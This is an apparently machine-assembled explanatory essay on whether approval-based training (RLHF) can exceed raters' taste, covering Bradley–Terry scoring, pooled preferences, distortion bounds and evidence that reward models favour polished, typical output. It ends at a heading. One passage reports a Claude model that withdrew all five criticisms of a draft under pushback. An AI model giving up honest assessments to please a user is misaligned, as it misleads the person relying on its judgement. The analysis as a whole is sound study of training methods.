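# Whether approval-based training can exceed the taste of the people giving approval

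## What approval-based training is, and what it would mean to exceed the raters

Approval-based training means training an AI model to produce outputs that win more approval, either from people or from other models standing in for them. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Developers can train a model on arithmetic or code by rewarding correct answers, because a program can check them. No program can check a short story, an illustration or a research idea in this way, so developers use approval instead. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF gives the example of two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can prefer one poem without being able to mark the other wrong. People disagree about whether such training can yield work better than the approvers' own taste, and part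 of the disagreement is over what that would mean.

Suppose a company wants a model that writes good short stories. It prompts the model for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter addressed to his predecessor, and the model writes two. In Story A, the keeper tracks down his predecessor, hands over the letter and makes a friend. In Story B, he writes back in his predecessor's name, the replies keep coming, and the story breaks off in the middle of a letter. Five raters (the people whose choices supply the training signal) read both, and four pick A. The company gathers thousands of such choices on other prompts and trains the model on them.

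Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, did much the same thing in *Rewarding Creativity*. They had professional screenwriters judge more than 4,000 pairs of stories, trained one model to predict such judgements, and then trained a second model to write stories that the first would score highly.

### From choices to a trained model

The process usually starts with a reference model, a model already trained on good examples so that it responds to a prompt instead of continuing the text. It writes several outputs for the same prompt, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A rater then makes a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two outputs is better. Some raters are also asked how much better it is, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winner is only better than the alternatives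 shown, and that a model can learn from a comparison in which both answers are wrong. The comparison also leaves out the rater's reasons. The screenwriters' labels at Alibaba, for example, recorded which story was better but not why.

The next step turns wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

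Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two stories, exp is the exponential function (the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets), and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The odds of A winning are this probability divided by the probability that B wins, or exp(r(A) − r(B)). The natural logarithm of the odds therefore equals the difference in scores. Four votes to one give odds of 4 to 1, so the scores of Story A and Story B differ by about 1.4. Because the predictions depend only on this difference, adding ten points to every story's score doesn't change them.

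In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It could fail because real preferences drift over time and depend on how someone frames the question. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of single scores can represent. The formula also treats the fifth rater's dissent as chance variation around a score that all five share. This assumption matters a good deal to the argument that pooled approval favours safe work.

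Developers cannot collect votes on every story a model might write, so they fit a reward model to the votes they have. This is typically a language model with its last layer changed to output one number. Its training penalises each comparison by −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The finished reward model can score a story that no rater has seen. Its score combines everything that influenced the raters' choices, including tone, length, coherence, mood and taste. A model trained on these scores is rewarded for predicted approval, which can differ from actual approval. The reward model that Li and colleagues built, which writes out an analysis before giving a verdict, agreed with human judges 68% of the time, while random guessing between two stories would give 50%.

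In the last step the developers train the story-writing model to earn high scores, while a penalty holds it near the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, and without some restraint the trained model can collapse into producing a few high-scoring answers over and over. The quantity to maximise is

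average of r(y) − β · average of log[p(y) / p_ref(y)]

where y is an output, such as one complete story; r(y) is its score from the reward model; p(y) is the probability that the model in training writes y in response to the prompt; and p_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model would have written it. Both averages run over the outputs of the model in training. The second average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The number β (beta) sets the price of parting. The model that does best on this trade-off has a simple form:

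p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so the formula often appears without it, as p(y) proportional to p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). To derive the formula, we can move the score inside the logarithm, which turns the quantity being maximized into −β times the average of log[p(y) / (p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]. Apart from a constant, that is −β times the divergence between the model in training and the distribution in the formula. A divergence is never below zero and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best p is the one in the formula.

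The lighthouse stories show how much β matters. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either story, and the reward model has learned the gap of 1.4 exactly. With β at 1, the trained model writes Story A four times as often as Story B, which matches the split on the panel. With β at 0.5, the ratio is 16 to 1. With β at 0.1, it is about a million to one, so a four-to-one majority on the panel becomes near-unanimity in the model's output. The reference model also affects the ratio. If it had been a hundred times likelier to write B than A, the trained model would still write B twenty-five times as often as A with β at 1.

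Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, this kind of training shifts weight among things the reference model could already write, however rarely. *The RLHF Book*, Lambert's textbook, favours a similar "elicitation" view, in which the base model determines most of the potential and later training draws it out. However, the formula describes an ideal end point that real training runs only approximate. Developers may also repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's outputs and training again. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that developers can skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, but the end point is the same. The mathematics has changed little since then, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) presents the same comparison model and penalised objective as standard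 background.

The comparisons can come from an AI model instead of a person. In the story-writing experiment of *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the rater during training was a version of Google's Gemini model. It was told to read a prompt and two stories and choose the better one overall, considering fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. Li and colleagues used both human and AI judgments, supplementing the screenwriters' choices with pairs on which several AI models all agreed. Approval can also come from readers who don't know they are rating anything. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built about 6,000 of their training pairs from stories on the Chinese site Douban, counting the story with more readers as the winner. The formulas are the same wherever the choices come from, but that doesn't settle how far to trust an AI judge's choices.

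### Taste, skill and liking

Taste here means the ability to tell better work from worse when no external test settles the matter. People can have this judgment without being able to make the work themselves. An editor may see at once which of two drafts works but be unable to write either. Some gifted writers, in turn, cannot tell which of their own books is the good one.

Taste also differs from liking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains the difference through Immanuel Kant's example of Canary wine. If one person enjoys the wine and another does not, neither is mistaken. But someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming more than that they enjoyed it. They think the opposite verdict would be wrong, even if a majority held it. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), denied that either votes or proofs could ground a judgement of taste. Even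 if one rejects the rest of his theory, this is a difficulty for approval-based training, which has only votes to work with. On Kant's view, the four votes for Story A are at most evidence that it is the better story. If being better is nothing more than being liked, the votes come close to settling which story is better.

Recent papers on AI define taste in different ways. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) defines it as telling good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fit to the brief, as distinct from what people click on and share. By that definition, Xia and colleagues' reader counts measure something other than taste, or at least a mixture of taste and other things. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) treats taste as judgement about which direction to take in a long piece of work, where the advantage of the better choice shows only later. That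 definition suits research ideas, some of which eventually succeed or fail visibly, but it suits fiction less well, because later events may never show which lighthouse story was better.

### Four senses of "exceed"

A model might exceed its raters by producing better work than they could make. The raters can judge this with their existing taste, by comparing the model's story with one of their own. If they prefer the model's story, training may not be the reason, because the reference model may have written better than the raters before training began. Crediting the training also requires comparing the trained model with the reference model.

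A model might instead exceed its raters by judging more reliably than any single one of them. This could be the reward model, or the trained model when someone asks it for a verdict. Individual raters tire and have private aversions, and a single rater can be easy to outdo. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) cites evidence that individual peer reviewers agree about the quality of papers at rates barely above chance. Any claim that a model is reliable needs to specify whether it reliably predicts the panel's majority verdict or reliably picks the better story, because a model that predicts the verdict correctly can still pick the worse story when the whole panel shares a blind spot.

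In a more demanding sense, a system exceeds its raters when it reaches judgements they would endorse only after study. Kant describes a young poet who insists that his poem is beautiful, though the public and his friends disagree, and who later changes his mind of his own accord, once practice has sharpened his judgement. By his own standards, his taste has improved. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a version of this for AI, an agent that takes whichever action its human overseer would rate highest "if he considered it at length", whether or not the overseer ever does. Christiano is comfortable with a few hours of reflection, but warns that very long reflection might change what the overseer cares about, making it less clear whose approval the agent is predicting.

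Finally, a model's work might be good in a way that the raters would never recognise, however long they studied it. In Christiano's chess example, an ideal player makes moves that are good, which need not be the moves its overseer thinks are good. The result of a chess game can eventually expose the difference, but fiction has no comparable result. Exceeding the raters in this sense is also possible only if Kant's side of the argument about liking is right. Anyone who thinks a story is good only insofar as its raters would approve of it, now or on reflection, will deny that a model's work can be good in this way.

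In the lighthouse example, the model can exceed the raters in some senses and not in others. If none of the five raters writes fiction, and all of them prefer the trained model's stories to their own attempts, the model exceeds them in what it can produce. If the reward model predicts the panel's majority on new pairs better than any one member does, it exceeds each of them in reliability, at least about the panel's verdicts. But suppose four of the raters missed a detail in story B, which mentions in passing that no boat has called at the lighthouse all winter, so the keeper must be writing both sides of the correspondence. On a second reading all five would choose B. The company recorded their choices after a first reading, so the reward model learned a gap of 1.4 in favour of A, and training made stories like A more common. On this pair the model has moved away from what its raters would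 endorse after study, even though it writes better than they do.

Finally, suppose the sentences of Story B follow the cadence of a form of lament that none of the five raters knows or would come to hear, however often they reread the story. Their votes would be the same without the cadence. The answers would change again if the raters were five celebrated novelists. The trained model might well write worse than every one of them, while its reward model still predicted the panel's choices more consistently than any of them could.

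## The argument that pooled approval favours safe work

Pooled approval combines many raters' judgements into one training score, as if they all came from a single person. Critics argue that it pushes models towards competent, inoffensive work even when the raters have good taste. Suppose the raters are five celebrated novelists. Each loves a different strange story, dislikes the other four, and finds a sixth, tidy story acceptable. The tidy story beats each strange one by four votes to one, although it is nobody's favourite. A model trained on these votes will learn to write tidy stories.

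People who make this argument often conflate three effects. Averaging can lower the score of work that some raters dislike. Counting votes hides how much a minority loves something. Training can then make a model produce almost nothing but the kind of work that had a modest lead in approval. A remedy for one of these effects may not fix the others.

### Scores and votes

Suppose a hundred raters score two poems about winter out of ten. Poem A is strange, and forty raters give it 10 while sixty give it 5. Poem B is pleasant, and all hundred give it 6. A's mean score is 7 and B's is 6, so training on mean scores would push a model towards poems like A. But companies mostly collect comparisons. If each rater picks the poem they scored higher, B wins with 60% of the votes. The sixty who choose B prefer it by one point and the forty who choose A prefer it by four, but each vote counts equally.

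Changing the scores for A can change which poem has the higher mean without changing a single vote:

| Score for A from the forty | Score for A from the sixty | Mean for A | Mean for B | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 10 | 3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 40% |
| 7 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 40% |

When the sixty give A only 3, A loses on the mean score as well as on the vote. Still, averaging does not penalise disagreement as such. A poem that half the raters score 10 and half score 2 has the same mean as one that everybody scores 6. But scores stop at 10, which limits how far a poem's admirers can raise its mean. If everyone gives B an 8, the forty can put A only two points ahead, so the sixty must give A at least 6.7 for it to draw level. As the competent alternative improves, it therefore becomes harder for divisive work to match its mean.

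### From a majority to nearly all of the output

B's 60% of the vote corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the penalty β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either poem, the trained model's odds of writing B are exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so it writes B about 98% of the time.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe a trained model that produces each of two possible outputs in proportion to p_ref · v^(1/β), where v is the output's share of the vote. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. The same formula applies to trivial preferences, so if 55% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, a model trained with β at 0.1 uses that word 88% of the time.

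None of this favours safe work in particular. If the company trained on mean scores instead, A's one-point lead in the first row would give it odds of about 22,000 to 1, and the output would be just as uniform, but strange. Uniformity and safeness are therefore separate faults, though models trained on comparisons may have both.

The reference model produces some kinds of work more often than others, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats as a bias in the method. Strange work is usually among the less frequent kinds. If the reference model wrote ten poems like B for every one like A, poems like A would make up about 6% of the output at β = 1, even though A got 40% of the vote.

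Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near the reference and one that rewards variety. At the right setting, the winter poems would appear in a 60–40 split, which restores the minority's share but still leaves B more common. In their experiments, the best results came from a setting between the standard one and full proportionality, and quality fell when they increased variety further. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their dataset. They suggest that some of this disagreement is random error, which overweighting the majority helps to remove, and they cite work that attributes much of it to noise.

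It then matters a lot whether dissenting votes are mistakes or differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two other datasets in which several raters had judged each pair. Excluding ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They read samples of the disputed pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to matters on which reasonable people differ, such as length, complexity and how to interpret vague prompts. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the sampled disputes in one dataset and 22% in the other. One of these disputes concerned a request for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky".

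Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Developers often replace the individual votes with the majority's verdict before training, so a 60–40 split is recorded as a plain win and the gap of 0.405 in the worked example is too small. Training on every individual vote did not solve the problem. The public release of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets, left out the samples with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it would have had little chance to learn to recognise divisive work.

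### What pooled comparisons recover

The pooled score follows the majority when there are only two poems, but with more than two it follows a different rule, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. If developers compare randomly chosen pairs, have unlimited data and fit one Bradley–Terry score per output, the scores rank the outputs by Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

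We can also get the Borda count by taking the output's percentile in each rater's own ranking and averaging the percentiles. A rater's favourite poem out of a hundred therefore counts the same whether the rater liked it slightly more than the others or far more.

This rule can mark down a divisive poem that most people love. Suppose 60% of raters rank a poem first out of a hundred and the rest rank it ninetieth. Most raters prefer it to any rival, but the average across all raters puts it above only 64% of its rivals. A poem that every rater ranks second ranks above 99% of its rivals, so it scores higher. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of Borda-like rules, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

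But the rule can also favour a poem that would lose a majority vote. Suppose 40% of raters rank A first and 60% rank it fiftieth, while everyone ranks B fortieth. B wins 60% of its direct comparisons with A. But across all comparisons, A ranks above about 70% of its rivals on average and B above about 61%, so the reward model scores A higher. Pooled approval therefore doesn't simply follow the majority, contrary to a common complaint. A minority's enthusiasm raises a poem's score only by moving it past other poems in their rankings, so it has no further effect once they rank the poem first.

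Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility (how much raters value an output, averaged over all of them) if raters' values vary around the average in the same way for every output. This condition covers a good deal of ordinary noise, but not the winter poems, where raters agree about B and disagree about A. In general, raters' values vary more than usual on divisive work. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. In the table of scores above, for example, the votes are identical but the means differ.

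Their own example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones badly.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) constructed a case they call "mediocrity promotion". A third of readers value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third reverse these values. The last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but the medium one has the highest Borda count.

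The medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons. But with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each kind of summary equal probability, training on the pooled votes would produce a medium summary about 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% for training on average utility. Most of that difference arises because the votes don't capture how good the other summaries are for the readers who want them.

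Shirali and colleagues found something similar in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each response. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Modestly changing how often each response appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. Developers therefore influence what counts as popular when they choose which outputs to compare, and collecting more votes does not remove this influence.

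### How much average utility the votes can lose

So far the raters of the winter poems have always chosen the one they scored higher. Real raters are less consistent, and how often they choose a poem is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores, as in the first row of the table. The forty, who put A four points ahead, choose it 98% of the time. The sixty, who put B only one point ahead, choose B 73% of the time. A now wins 55% of the pooled votes. If every rater were twice as decisive, B would lead again with 53%. More decisive raters can therefore make the pooled vote a worse guide to average utility. In the limit, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, perfectly reliable comparisons give no information about how strong the preferences are.

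Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They assume that each user values each output somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what they could have had. Let s stand for how decisively users choose. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, which here already stands for the penalty.) If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

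(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.1 when s is 1 and about 2.5 when s is 5.

The proof uses a small group of users with a strong preference. Take s = 5, and suppose that about 9% of users value one odd poem at 1 and every other poem at 0. The remaining 91% value the odd poem at 0 and all the others at 0.04. The small group almost always chooses the odd poem over another, while the rest favour the other poem only slightly, so the vote splits evenly on every pair of poems. The odd poem provides two and a half times the average utility of any other, but no method of counting the votes can identify it.

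Nash learning from human feedback reaches this floor. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. When nothing holds the model near its reference, RLHF's distortion is at least about s for large s, which is twice the floor. If the model is held near its reference, the distortion can grow exponentially with s.

The exponential case needs a particular set-up. Most comparisons involve a popular poem that the reference model almost never writes. Two other poems make up nearly all of the reference model's output. The majority mildly likes one of them, while only a tiny minority wants the other. Both usually lose to the popular poem, but the minority's favourite loses slightly less often, so the reward model scores it higher. The penalty keeps the trained model from writing the popular poem, so it writes the minority's favourite instead. A poem that hardly anyone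 wants is the opposite of safe work, so the result is better evidence that pooled votes can mislead than that they always mislead in one direction.

Haghtalab also co-wrote a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". In it, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs that raters compare and the outputs that the reference model writes. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to s multiplied by a measure of the mismatch. With no mismatch, a case that Gölz and colleagues had left open, it grows only in proportion to s, as the best possible method's does.

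A developer can come close to meeting this condition by asking raters to compare samples from the reference model. The pairs that Xia and colleagues built do not meet it, because they use stories that people posted on Douban. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. That is reassuring about average usefulness but less so about blandness, because the output with the highest average utility may itself be the safe one.

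A policy can also have no distortion and still serve everyone poorly. Brodkey and colleagues imagine two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both types alike averages 0.5, while giving each type its preferred response averages 1. In their experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their own method, which can serve different groups differently. Similarly, much of what the five novelists lose comes from having to share one story, and a better way of counting their votes would not recover it.

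### Hurried raters and products for everyone

Lambert's *Why AI writing is mid*, written for Interconnects when GPT-5 Pro was among the leading models, gives the pooling argument as one reason AI prose is mediocre. He argues that companies tune models for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is, and that aggregate preferences suppress quirks.

His other reasons would apply even if all raters had identical tastes. Good prose often takes longer to read, but companies often pay raters per comparison. Raters therefore earn less if they take their time, so they have little reason to read the lighthouse stories twice. Style also competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty in the same training, and is harder to measure. Developers train models not to express strong opinions, but Lambert thinks the best writing expresses a clear one.

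These causes call for different remedies. Paying raters by the hour might help with the rushed reading but wouldn't reduce the influence of the average user. Lambert writes from experience of training models and gives no measurements, so we can't tell from his essay how much each cause matters. He offers one suggestive example, GPT-4.5, which by most reports had only light fine-tuning and wrote slightly better prose. OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because, he says, it was slow and uneconomic. He thinks a company could train a great writer if it rebuilt the later stages of training for that purpose, but he sees little money in doing so.

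In November 2026, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued more broadly that taste consists mainly of what a person rejects. Its examples are Tolstoy, who felt "an irresistible repulsion and tedium" on reading Shakespeare, and Virginia Woolf, who despised *Ulysses*, which Nabokov thought the greatest prose of its century. The essay argues that a company that sells to everyone cannot sell a product that rejects most things, because sooner or later it would insult each customer's favourites.

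One way to make the essay's point precise is to suppose that Woolf and Nabokov are the only two raters, and that they compare *Ulysses* with a novel both find passable. The vote splits one to one and the gap in scores is zero. The gap would also be zero if neither cared which book won, so pooled votes cannot distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

The essay's own evidence is weaker. Its author showed the draft to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and then withdrew all five under pushback. This suggests that the model defers to the person it is talking to, but a model that defers in conversation need not write timid fiction. The author also concedes that the obstacle is commercial, not an intrinsic inability of AI to have taste. One reader replied that the essay had in effect described the solution, which is to let the model be opinionated. If so, the barrier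 is what companies choose to sell. If a developer picked raters who wanted intolerance, approval-based training could reward it as readily as tolerance.

### When the safe answer is the better one

Most of the mathematical work described here treats average utility as the goal and criticises pooled votes for missing it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make a serious case for that goal in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, using a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a society's preferences under uncertainty obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Shirali and colleagues add that giving some people more weight than others needs a strong justification.

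Someone who accepts this can object when the votes favour B but the means favour A. That objection doesn't apply to the second row of the table, where A averages only 5.8 despite its forty devoted admirers. In that case, the safe poem is the right one to write. A critic who still prefers A has to claim that the forty have better taste than the sixty, and no method of adding up scores can establish that.

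The means are also less reliable than they look, because averaging scores across people assumes that a 10 from one rater reflects as strong a preference as a 10 from another. If the forty are generous markers who would have given most odd poems a 10, A's average of 7 is weak evidence of its value. Votes avoid this problem by ignoring intensity, so a company that doesn't trust its raters' numbers has a reason to prefer votes. Votes also limit the influence of anyone with extreme preferences. That is bad for the students who need Pell Grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever minority has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

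Safe work can also be good work. Despite his complaints, Lambert says that literary prose would be worse for most of his uses of AI. Someone reading medicine instructions or a contract summary wants a text that no reader will misunderstand, and a large majority preferring the plainer version is good evidence that it meets that need. A large majority is weaker evidence of quality for the lighthouse stories, because the raters may be voting for the story that was easiest to finish.

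## Evidence on whether preference training makes output conventional

If pooled approval favours safe work, training on it should make models more conventional. Researchers have found signs of this in both images and text, but these could have causes other than pooling and optimisation. Individual raters may prefer conventional work. Imitating example answers can also make output less varied, so the narrowing may happen earlier, when developers use this method to turn a base model, which only continues text, into the reference model.

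### Requests for ugly pictures

Artists sometimes want a picture that most people would call ugly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether image generators would make one on request. They took 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, unpleasant colours or a gloomy mood. Ten image models then drew a picture from each original caption and another from its rewritten version. An AI model judged which picture in each pair better matched the rewritten caption, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human judges.

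DanceFlux did worst. It is a version of the Flux image model trained on a reward model for general attractiveness and a measure of how well pictures match their prompts. About 64% of the time, its picture from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its picture from the plain one did. Playground, a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for attractiveness, also followed the rewritten captions less often than the original model. But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on a reward model called PickScore showed no detectable drop, although its pictures became prettier.

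Flux Krea followed the unusual requests best of the four Flux models, even though it also had preference training. Its developers tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general standard, which may have helped. But they also started from a rawer version of Flux and may have tuned it only lightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whose taste they used.

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. They gave each model both pictures and the rewritten caption, then checked whether it scored the matching picture higher. The table combines their results with information from a second paper about whose choices each reward model was trained on.

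| Model | Source of the choices | Scored the matching picture higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | none | 96.5% |
| CLIP | none | 91.3% |
| PickScore | users of image generators | 85.1% |
| HPS | users of image generators | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | annotators and Midjourney users | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP only measure how well a picture fits a text, so their success shows that the captions weren't too hard to understand. HPSv3 usually scored the prettier picture higher, even though it didn't match the caption. For a caption that specified poor lighting, missing background detail and visual noise, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that had them and 11.56 to the one that didn't.

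The two reward models that learned only from users' choices did better than those that learned mainly from annotators' choices. This may be because users write their own prompts and know what they want, while an annotator may pick the nicer picture. The reward models also differ in age, design and training images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

HPSv3 did no better with unhappy faces. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, and used prompts that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than the happy one 19% of the time, the frightened face 32% and the sad face 44%. They also generated clean counterparts, with the same content, for 2,928 photographs that had deliberate effects such as blur and grain. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even when the prompt described the effect.

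In the best-known result, HPSv3 scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI images often reach 10 to 15. In their conference poster, Guo and colleagues add Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, which scored 1.73. About 10,000 other paintings averaged 5.86. These scores show that HPSv3 doesn't track artistic reputation, but they are weaker evidence of a fault than the caption experiment. Many people might prefer the polished image to the Munch, whereas a sharp picture is wrong when someone has asked for a blurred one.

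### How HPSv3 came to like polish

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from 1.17 million comparisons. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, agreeing about 80% of the time. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main collection. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs for which they had more than 95% confidence in the annotators' verdict.

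Guo and colleagues object that this procedure throws away disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up. A pair that split the raters 60–40, like the winter poems, would probably not get through. Ordinary pooling would at least count the votes of the outvoted minority. Before any judging begins, the entry test also selects annotators who agree with one another. However, the filter covered only part of the data. Ma and colleagues also took choices directly from Midjourney's users, without an entry test or a confidence threshold. Guo and colleagues omit this.

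The choice of images may also have mattered. Ma and colleagues wanted good photographs to set an upper standard, so they kept those in the top 10% of each category on an automatic beauty score and wrote captions from them to use as prompts. If most prompts describe something attractive, a reward model can predict the annotators' choices well by rewarding polish, and its training data contains few prompts where polish is a mistake. The annotators might have chosen correctly if given such prompts. In Guo and colleagues' check, human judges had no great difficulty telling which picture matched the request.

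For images, then, some reward models already have the bias before they are used to train any generator, so optimisation can't be its only source. The results don't separate the effect of the annotators' taste from the effects of filtering and prompt choice. DanceFlux suggests that a generator trained on a biased score acquires the bias. The PickScore result suggests that a reward model with less of the bias does less harm, although two generators are too few to establish this.

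### Raters' preference for familiar text

The evidence about raters is more direct for text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings of AI answers. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had been rated equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability two base models gave it, reasoning that a model trained on vast amounts of text gives high probability to ordinary text. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

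They model a rater's approval as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log p_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the output's real usefulness, p_ref(y) is again its probability under the reference model, and α (alpha) measures how much raters favour typical text. Putting this score into the formula for the best trained model gives

p(y) proportional to p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is above zero, training raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Suppose that a strange poem and a tidy poem are equally good, and that the reference model writes ten tidy ones for each strange one. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the trained model writes a hundred tidy poems for each strange one. This would happen even if all the raters had identical tastes, so it doesn't require pooling, and more votes wouldn't prevent it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*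 (2026) points out that a reward model that captured the raters' preferences perfectly would also capture the preference that α measures.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, but they fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. Their estimates therefore can't be put straight into the formula, where they would give a power of about 7 with β at 0.1. For poems 200 tokens long, the same preference corresponds to an α of only about 0.003. With β between 0.01 and 0.1, the ten-to-one ratio would then become between 11 and 19 to one. The measurement is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but much weaker evidence that this preference accounts for most of the lost variety.

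Even when two answers were equally correct, the more typical one may have been clearer or better organised, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. HelpSteer covers general requests to an assistant, so the same raters might judge fiction differently.

The remedy in the paper's title is to prompt the model for five stories instead of one, with an estimate of each story's probability. Asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," a model repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who vanishes from the home she shares with a man named Liam. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. Across creative tasks, the method raised an automatic measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. People also rated pairs of outputs as less alike. On a scale where 4 means very dissimilar,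 the rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories. Training had evidently made unusual stories rare without removing the model's ability to write them.

### Many models, one river

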